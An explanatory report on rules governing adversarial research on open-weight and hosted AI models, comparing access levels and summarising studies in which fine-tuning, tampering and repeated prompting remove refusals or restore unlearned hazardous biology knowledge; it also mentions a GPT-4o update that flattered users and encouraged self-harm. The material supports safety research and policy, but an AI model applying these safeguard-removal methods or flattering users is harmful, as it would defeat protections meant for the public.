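# Tiered access rules for adversarial research on open-weight and hosted AI models

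## What do access rules for attacking AI models regulate?

Access rules determine who may do adversarial research on AI models, which methods they may use and which models they may test. Adversarial research means deliberately trying to make a model fail or break its rules, to measure or fix the weakness. University groups, government institutes, independent evaluators and AI companies do this work. The rules differ a good deal between models that anyone can download and models that a company runs on its own servers.

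A student might write a few hundred prompts meant to get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. She can download a model such as Meta's Llama, run the prompts on a university machine and count the answers. If none of the prompts works, she can retrain her copy until it stops refusing and record how much training that took. Meta sees none of this. If she sends the same prompts to a company's chatbot, they arrive under her account and run on the company's computers, where software may block them and staff may look into them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company offering remote access can authenticate its users and cut them off at any time, while a model on someone's own hardware is hard or impossible to monitor. The student could therefore lose her chatbot account over an experiment that nobody would notice on the downloaded model.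 She also can't retrain the chatbot unless the company sells that as a service.

Her prompts and her purpose are the same on both days. The only thing that has changed is who holds the model.

### Weights, safeguards and degrees of access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download. This is a weaker condition than open source. Meta's Llama, for example, is open-weight but not open source, because its license is restrictive and Meta does not release the training code. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The categories overlap because companies also host open-weight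 models for paying customers. A researcher who uses one of those services works under its rules, but she could download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on new examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which attackers then undo with more fine-tuning.

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, and its location matters for access rules. Trained refusals are in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can train them out. Classifiers are separate systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful; the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such "guard models" as add-ons. A company's classifiers and account monitoring stay on its own servers. An outsider can probe them but can't switch them off,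 and a student who works only on a downloaded copy learns nothing about them.

The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so whoever has one doesn't need a different jailbreak for each request.

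How much of a model the researcher can see and change is a matter of degree. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapt three terms from software testing:

- Black-box access lets a researcher choose inputs, send them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or the activity of some of its artificial neurons.
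- White-box access is full access: the weights, all the internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune.

"De facto white-box" access is a form of grey-box access that comes close to full white-box access. A researcher can run any process on the model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. This makes it possible to study a model's internals without possessing the model, whereas downloading the weights gives a researcher both.

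Fine-tuning fits these categories awkwardly. Casper and colleagues list it as a white-box technique, yet some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without showing them the weights. NIST's vocabulary is probably more useful for writing rules because it separates what attackers know about a model from what they can do to it. "Query access" means being able to send inputs. "Model control" means being able to modify the parameters, which both open weights and a public fine-tuning service allow.

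### The five parts of a rule

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on how developers can let people use AI systems without handing over the systems themselves, sorts controls on use by who, what, when, where, why and how. For adversarial research, access rules mostly regulate five things: who does the research, which methods they use, which model they attack, where they work and what happens to the results. Providers usually consider a researcher's purpose when deciding who gets access, since they have little to judge it by except who is asking and what they declare.

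Access rules can regulate who uses a model. The provider of a hosted model can vet people before letting them in and offer different levels of access to different kinds of user. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and refuse access to anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Selecting users works less well when the model can be downloaded. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gating unreliable in that case because approved researchers can pass the files to colleagues, though she thinks it still puts up a useful barrier.

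Access rules can regulate the method of attack, for example by permitting prompting but forbidding fine-tuning, or by capping the number of queries. Caps help prevent someone from collecting enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that rate limits may also keep evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically significant result.

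**The target model.** "The model" can mean the bare weights, a chatbot with its classifiers attached, or an unreleased version that the company has never trained to refuse. An attack on the chatbot might fail because of the model or because of the classifiers, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box access doesn't let an auditor examine the classifiers separately. Charnock and colleagues see value in letting evaluators query versions without refusals, which show more accurately what a model can do. Those versions would also help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Hosted models can change without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system.

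Specifying which model a researcher may attack only partly limits which systems the attack can affect. NIST reports that some attacks developed on open-weight models also succeed against closed systems that offer only API access. A student who never uses a company's service can therefore still produce an attack that works on it.

**The place of work** may be the researcher's own computer, a rented cloud machine, the provider's interface or a supervised room. Permission to run a model locally is of little use without the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 of graphics chips, even in a compressed format, while small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. For more tightly controlled settings, Charnock and colleagues point to measures that other industries already use when they let inspectors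 in: on-site document review rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and bans on wireless connections from outside devices.

Access rules regulate what researchers may do with their results. An outside evaluator with deep access to a company's model may learn which bypasses work and where a classifier is weak, which Charnock and colleagues count among the main security risks of wider access. The usual legal remedies are non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement. Someone who downloads a model normally signs no such agreement. A license may set conditions, but the developer has no practical way to review her findings before she publishes them.

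### Attacking a model and attacking with one

The term "AI security research" covers two activities, and the rules for them have different purposes. The first is attacking a model's own safeguards. NIST calls the attacker's aim in this case "misuse enablement", the deliberate circumvention of restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. The second is using a model to study attacks on other software, such as looking for flaws in a web server. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two. Red-teaming, in AI, is often a search for inputs that induce undesirable behavior in a model. Penetration testing is a simulated cyberattack in which authorized experts or AI systems try to find weaknesses in a computer system or network before real attackers do.

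The two activities require permission from different people. Suppose a hospital hires a security analyst to test its network, and she asks a hosted model for help. The hospital has authorized the test, but the model's provider can't easily verify that, and its classifier may block her. If she then jailbreaks the model, she is doing both activities but has permission only to test the network. If she had used a downloaded model, no provider would have blocked her, but she would still have needed the hospital's permission. The distinction between open-weight and hosted models therefore matters a great deal for research on safeguards. It matters less for attacks on third parties' software, because the third party's rights do not depend on where the attacker's model runs.

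The distinction is less clear for AI agents, which use tools and take actions for a user. NIST notes that a prompting attack on an agent may manipulate the commands it sends to other programs and compromise the systems behind it. A researcher who only meant to test the model may therefore gain access to a database.

### How graded access developed

The idea of graded access to models grew out of arguments about publication. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. Shevlane later called this a very imprecise method. The smaller versions were worse at producing fake news, but they were also worse at most other things, and OpenAI could not control what people did with a copy once they had it.

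He thought the problem extended beyond GPT-2. Withholding information works well for facts, such as those in a patient's records, because a person can learn some without learning others. It works less well for know-how, because someone who knows enough to use a tool well usually knows enough to misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were concerned about offensive output. Users could either get no text from it or find substitute code online and use the complete chatbot.

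Structured access lets people use a model without giving them a copy of the model file. It requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. In an early example, OpenAI gave approved users access to GPT-3 through an interface and sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it would review case by case.

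Shevlane saw that this would hamper research on the models themselves and suggested ways around it. Researchers could send the developer an analysis program to run on the model and receive the results, or the developer could give trusted researchers access to more of the model through the interface. He also addressed the objection that structured access puts too much power in developers' hands. Part of his answer was that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, though this only helps if they do so.

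Solaiman set out the wider range of options in 2023, using generative systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level in Solaiman's gradient | What an outside researcher can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More at each stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple probing through an app or website | Midjourney |
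| Cloud or API | Send queries from code, sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, disable content filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of this, with training data and code as well | BigScience's BLOOM |

More open systems on this gradient are easier for outsiders to study and harder for developers to control. Staged release differs from the other entries on the list because it is a schedule for moving between levels, and the schedule can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar table that omits staged release, treats fine-tuning through an API as a separate level, and puts BLOOM below "fully open" because its license restricts how people may use it.

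Both tables sort models by what the developer hands over. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that this leaves out who should be allowed to have a given capability. They want regulating bodies to decide that, and they would require structured access for auditors and red-teamers at the two more capable of their three tiers. Their regime is a proposal, and the paper covers how to sort AI systems in more detail than what red-teamers may do once they have access.

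### Where the rules are written

No single code contains the rules for adversarial research. In 2023, Solaiman found no overarching standard even for releasing models responsibly, and no body to set one. Three years later, Charnock and colleagues found no common framework for describing the access that outside evaluators get. They report that companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

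A researcher therefore has to piece the rules together from several kinds of document. Open weights come with a license. Terms of service govern hosted models, and some companies run programs with separate conditions for vetted researchers. National law applies to both open-weight and hosted models. Platforms that distribute models also have their own terms. Hugging Face and GitHub can take down models modified for harmful purposes, so the student who retrained her copy of Llama might be allowed to keep it but not to share it there.

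These documents also differ in how easy they are to enforce. A license and a provider's terms of service might use the same words to forbid removing safeguards. But the provider can watch for violations and close the account, while the licensor first has to learn of a violation on a computer it can't see.

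## Which attack methods need the model's weights?

A student who has downloaded Llama can try any attack method on it if her computer is powerful enough. She can also send prompts to a company's chatbot, but anything further depends on what the company offers. Some companies return the probabilities behind an answer, and some sell fine-tuning. Full access to a closed model's internals is much rarer, and as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators having it.

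The table sorts the main methods roughly by how much access they need.

| Method | Question it answers | On an open-weight model | On a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Can an ordinary user make the model misbehave? | Yes | Yes, and the test includes the company's classifiers |
| Output probabilities | How likely is a harmful answer, even if it rarely appears? | Yes | Only if the provider returns them |
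| Fine-tuning through a provider's interface | Can a customer train the refusals away? | Yes, if a company hosts the model, but a researcher can do more on her own copy | Only if the provider sells it, and within its limits |
| Reading or altering internal activations | What does the model represent, and does it have abilities that prompts fail to bring out? | Yes | Not through ordinary interfaces |
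| Using gradients | Which changes to the input would do most to make the model fail? | Yes | Not through ordinary interfaces |
| Changing the weights freely | How much effort does it take to remove a safeguard or restore removed knowledge? | Yes | No |

### What each kind of access adds

Testers who attack a model by prompting can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. Even a thousand failed prompts are therefore little evidence that no prompt would succeed, and the worst behavior testers find by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

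Output probabilities help evaluators measure rare failures. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But the model assigns a probability to each possible next token as it writes, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If the provider returns these probabilities for the harmful answer, the evaluator can calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to appear.

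A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, so an attacker who has gradients needs less guesswork. Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones, since they use many queries to estimate gradients that an attacker with the weights could compute. The advantage is clearest for image models, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text changes a whole token at a time, which makes gradients harder to use, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks, but they find different failures from gradient methods. People tend to write attacks in ordinary language, while gradient methods often produce gibberish.

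Activations are the signals inside a network as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. She can look for pandering in the model's answers to prompts, but with the activations she can also check whether its internal signals differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If no classifier could tell the two groups apart from those signals, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless answers. The tools for reading activations are still imperfect, so the evidence is rarely this clean.

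### Evidence that deeper access finds more

Casper and colleagues based their 2024 argument on a survey of earlier research and did not compare the methods experimentally. Che and colleagues ran an experiment comparing them a year later.

Che and colleagues began with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, in this case dual-use biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tested each model with five attacks that changed only the input and six "tampering" attacks that changed activations or weights. They measured success by the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge.

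The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method lowered its score to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only use prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The fine-tuning attacks were also short. None took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step was enough to raise the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. The adversarial fine-tuning used text from biology papers, which may have taught the models something new, but 128 examples seem far too few to explain recoveries of more than 30 points. Che and colleagues achieved recoveries of that size against every unlearning method that left the model generally useful. One method resisted most of the fine-tuning, but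 it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

These results matter most for models that outsiders can modify. Che and colleagues also asked whether evaluators could use tampering to anticipate risks from prompts that nobody has tried yet, which would make it useful for hosted models too. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The result held for 60 of the 65 when they repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

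So fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, possibly a very cautious one. For the model that went from 26% to 66%, the best prompt attack reached 28%. If a company hosted that model, guarded the weights and offered no fine-tuning, the 66% figure would greatly overstate what customers could get out of it with the study's five input attacks. It would be a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights. Tampering results helped predict the worst input attack, but only modestly. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

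Che and colleagues also attacked nine models that developers had tuned, eight to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting. With only nine models, though, they found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked and how well input attacks worked. All the models in both experiments derive from the same Llama model, so other models may behave differently.

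Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly each model complied with harmful requests. Every model, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defenses, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

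Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some tampered models looked harmful because they complied, even though they had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous. A student who retrains Llama and counts only refusals could mistake a weakened model for a harmful one.

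Stephen Casper co-wrote all three papers, so they don't independently confirm one another. Other groups can check the work, since Che and colleagues released 64 of their models and Hossain and colleagues released their code. The finding that safeguards in open-weight models are easy to remove seems well supported, more so than the claim that tampering is the right test for a hosted model.

People who have the weights may not use them for such tests. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 report no tampering attacks before release, even though anyone could tamper with the models afterwards.

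### What researchers do with open weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how often researchers use model weights and for what. For each of eight open-weight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned the family in the title or abstract, for a total of 557 papers. In 258 of these, or 242 without duplicates, they found passages showing that the researchers had done something a closed model's interface would not allow. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used them.

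About 67% of the papers that needed weights fine-tuned models, 27% examined the model's internals, and 27% compressed models to run on less hardware. The closed-model papers were far less varied. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting. The other eight papers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and were included only because Miller and colleagues searched for examples.

Two of the study's headline figures, "nearly 90%" and "50%", describe who wrote the papers that needed weights. Of those papers, 87% had at least one author at an academic institution, 50% had at least one at a company, and about 35% had both. Neither figure measures how much AI research needs weights. Dividing 258 by 557 wouldn't measure that either, because many of the remaining papers mentioned a model without using it, and Miller and colleagues also set aside papers that only prompted an open model.

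The study is indirect evidence about adversarial research because it classifies papers by what researchers did to a model, whatever their purpose. Its fine-tuning papers, for example, include attempts to teach models chemistry and Chinese. Some of the work was adversarial. In one paper, researchers used a model's internals to craft images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. In another, a group in Singapore identified the layers of a model that mattered most for safety and edited them to make the model resist jailbreaks, so defenders evidently need weights too. The sample ends in 2024, and choosing papers by citations favors older ones.

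### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Casper and colleagues call fine-tuning white-box access, a label that fits badly when the customer never sees the weights. Charnock and colleagues instead treat training on one's own data as grey-box access, and reserve "white-box" for researchers who can also choose the training objective, the measure that training tries to improve. This narrower definition is probably more useful for access rules, because a provider can easily let researchers train on their own data without letting them choose the objective.

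According to Miller and colleagues, customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service in June 2025 could upload up to 512 megabytes of data, choose one of three training methods and adjust a few settings. They could see summary measures of training progress but not what had changed inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit from one gigabyte during the study. A researcher who had planned an experiment around the old limit would have had to ask for an exception or change her design.

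Fine-tuning access alone can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of examples designed to undo its refusals, and the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of about 50,000 examples also weakened its refusals, although the data wasn't designed to do so. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore takes on some of the same risk as one that releases weights.

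The company has more ways to respond, though. Hossain and colleagues distinguish defenses built into a model before release from those that work during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. For open weights, only the built-in defenses are available, because nobody supervises what users do to their copies. A provider can use all three kinds and can also screen the training data that customers upload, but researchers have built training data that passes screening and still makes the model behave harmfully.

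Screening also hinders honest researchers. To test whether refusals survive fine-tuning, a researcher may need the kind of data that the provider's screening should block, so the better the screening works, the less she can learn as an ordinary customer. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators "unfiltered" fine-tuning, which would solve this for people the provider has approved. Even then, she would learn that the refusals had weakened but could not see why.

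### The cost of deeper access to a closed model

Information about a model's inner workings can help someone rebuild parts of it. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its architecture. Activations and gradients carry more risk because they may let someone recover internal parameters or, in the extreme case, the weights. The company would lose trade secrets, and anyone who rebuilt enough of the model to run it elsewhere could use it without the safeguards on the company's servers.

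The risk depends heavily on which numbers the provider shares. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. But the results of multiplying weights by activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. A rule that only forbids sharing weights would therefore block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute.

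One remedy is to keep the weights on the provider's servers and let researchers run their analyses through an interface. In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, so they can develop and debug their tests without access to anything secret. They then submit the tests to run on the real model. But it is hard to build an interface that is flexible enough for serious research and still prevents reconstruction. Casper and colleagues called this an open research problem in 2024. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still thought privacy-preserving tools needed to become more efficient on large computations. Secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments for sensitive data and code, still required all parties to be online at the same time.

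Researchers could also work at the company's offices, on machines the company controls. Casper and colleagues expect this to be more flexible than an interface, and they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site auditors could sign the same kinds of confidentiality agreement as employees. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors might then pose no greater risk of leaks than the company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. This argument seems reasonable for a small team of professional auditors but less convincing for dozens of university groups with changing members.

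Charnock and colleagues combine these considerations into three access levels for outside evaluators. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, including versions without refusals or classifiers, and the model's written reasoning | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and classifier responses | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
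| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and full access to the classifiers | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, and AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. Their reasoning on AL2 is a little uneven, because they say it is unlikely to pose significant security risks but warn elsewhere that grey-box access brings "more significant security risks" than prompting. The two statements are consistent only if interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar controls work as intended. Charnock and colleagues also had to rely on public information, so they may not know about all the access that companies already give some evaluators.

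The levels also cover time and background information, because evaluators can't make much use of deep access in a few days. AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 calls for longer. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Access to a model also doesn't settle how far an outsider can trust what the company says about it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "assurance levels" for audits of whole companies, including their security and internal use of AI. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They suggest that a few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on-site under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

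## Should the rules differ for open-weight and hosted models?

A student can retrain her own copy of Llama until it stops refusing, and nobody will intervene. To run the same experiment on a company's chatbot, she needs the company's cooperation. Four premises support giving her more freedom with the downloaded model:

1. Her tests touch no live service and no other users.
2. She controls the copy she is attacking.
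3. Nobody could enforce a ban.
4. Whatever the model can do is already public.

All four are at least partly true, but they mainly support letting her attack the model. They are much less relevant to whether she may share a modified version or publish how she made it.

### How well the premises hold up

An isolated experiment on the student's own machine affects nobody else while it runs. A text prompt sent to a hosted chatbot doesn't reach other customers either, though it uses some of the provider's computing time, and perhaps some staff time if her account looks like an attacker's. An agent with an internet connection isn't isolated and can affect outsiders wherever it runs. The first premise therefore gives open-weight research a smaller advantage than it seems to.

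A researcher's work also stops being isolated when she uploads her modified model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a single modification can give many people access to a model with weakened safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

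A researcher's control over her own copy of an open-weight model mostly makes her research better. She can keep one version for as long as she likes, because no provider can change or withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). She can also use the same public tools as real attackers, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes as more realistic than prompting the model from outside.

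Gaining control of the most capable open models is harder, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The framework treats this as a partial barrier to misuse, since mainly well-resourced attackers can overcome it, but it also keeps out university groups.

The third premise is also true, because a host's controls don't reach a downloaded copy. But a rule can be worth having even if people can easily break it, so the difficulty of enforcement alone doesn't show that the student should be free to do as she likes. The stronger objection to a ban is that it would probably stop a good deal of research but very little crime, because she puts her name on a paper that describes what she did, while someone who strips a model's safeguards to write scam emails tells nobody.

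The framework recommends that evaluations of open-weight models trigger precautions at lower levels of capability than evaluations of hosted ones, because precautions must come before release if nobody can control a model afterward. Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, is the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models, so it is arguing for stricter treatment of its own products.

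Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking abilities and published the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Until its weights are published, a model like this is hosted, and the premises about local copies don't apply.

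The fourth premise resembles "marginal risk", an idea that policymakers already use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the amount by which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. One can also ask how much risk a study adds. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model for under $200 of computing, so another paper showing that its refusals can be removed would give criminals almost nothing new.

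But research on a public model can produce things that aren't already public. Training the model on hazardous material that wasn't in its original training data may add knowledge that the original weights didn't contain. A researcher could also invent a more effective attack than those already known.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out another weakness in comparing a model with what already exists, which is that small increases in marginal risk can add up. For example, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's own tests before the August 2025 release of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b put the model only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's leading closed model on practical biorisk knowledge. Other open models, including versions of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well, so by that comparison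 the release added little risk. But if each developer compares its new model only with the best open model already available, every release can look harmless while the overall level of risk keeps rising.

### How far open models lag behind

The meaning of "already public" also depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. The estimates from 2025 and 2026 are all in months. If the lag were years, the strict rules on hosted models would protect abilities that nobody could download for a long time.

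Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the strongest open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This definition of catching up is generous, because the open model only has to be plausibly level with the older one. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

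The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so "four months" may make the gap sound smaller than it is. Epoch also gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones, and the leading closed companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it describes its data as imperfect.

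UK AISI looked only at cyber capabilities. In July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The strongest open model in its tests was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI considers the longer simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

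The institute warns that readers can't infer anything about other capabilities from these results. It also says the results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

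| Estimate | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter definition |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page and concerns GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor. Epoch and UK AISI used different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. But the cyber estimates suggest that open models are a little further behind in this area than the general average of four months.

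Open-weight models lag behind the best hosted models by about half a year, which gives some support to stricter rules for hosted models. At any moment the best hosted models can do things that no downloadable model can, and UK AISI values the delay as time for defenders to prepare. But this support is temporary, because if the lag holds, abilities that a company guards behind classifiers and account checks this winter will be downloadable by next summer, and anyone will be able to remove whatever refusals come with them. UK AISI's testers had little need to do this with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

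### When a flaw can't be fixed

Findings on open models sometimes apply to hosted ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, though they did not test transfer directly. They used a small open-weight model to help attack seven hosted models, which then correctly answered between 46% and 82% of 50 hazardous multiple-choice biology questions.

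This suggests that an experiment on a local copy can affect other people, but that is more a reason to publish carefully than to restrict the experiment. If the student finds a weakness on her own machine and tells the companies privately, they can protect their users without anyone having attacked a live service. So companies that host models benefit from her freedom to attack open ones.

The more serious objection is that an open-weight model is harder to repair after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous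 version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could publish a corrected version, but that would help only those who chose to install it.

Many applications are built on the same few open models, so a flaw in one model may spread to all the products based on it. Researchers can't easily tell which products have the flaw. Toh and Jain argue that tests of an original model don't carry over to versions that other people have retrained, compressed, merged with other models or connected to tools. A hospital that uses a modified Llama would have to test its own version.

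An attacker who reads about a flaw in an open model can use it on old copies forever, which could justify more secrecy about such flaws. The same permanence could equally justify less. A company that hosts a model can repair it while the finding is still secret, so a short delay before publication protects its users. For an open model there may be no repair to wait for, and the people running copies can't add a filter or switch to another model unless they know about the problem. The better choice probably depends on the flaw. If attackers already know how to exploit it, secrecy mainly harms the people running copies. If the attack is new and the damage could be severe, publishing the details may do more harm than a vague warning would prevent.

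Neither possibility is a good reason to stop researchers from looking, because the flaw is in the weights whether or not the student finds it. Sirisha Rambhatla, who helped lead the *TamperBench* study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that open models "remain essential to AI research and accountability" and that the weaknesses may not be unique to them.

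### The case for more testing of hosted models

There is also an argument for giving researchers more freedom with hosted models than with open-weight ones. Hosted chatbots serve the most people, and the most capable models are hosted, so they may need outside testing most. Testing them also does the most good, because a provider that learns of a flaw can fix it for every user at once. And only the live service includes the provider's classifiers. On this view, the present arrangement is backwards because it gives researchers the most freedom with open-weight models, where their findings are least likely to lead to fixes.

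The best evidence that hosted models need more scrutiny comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the leading models of four companies in July 2026. They combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

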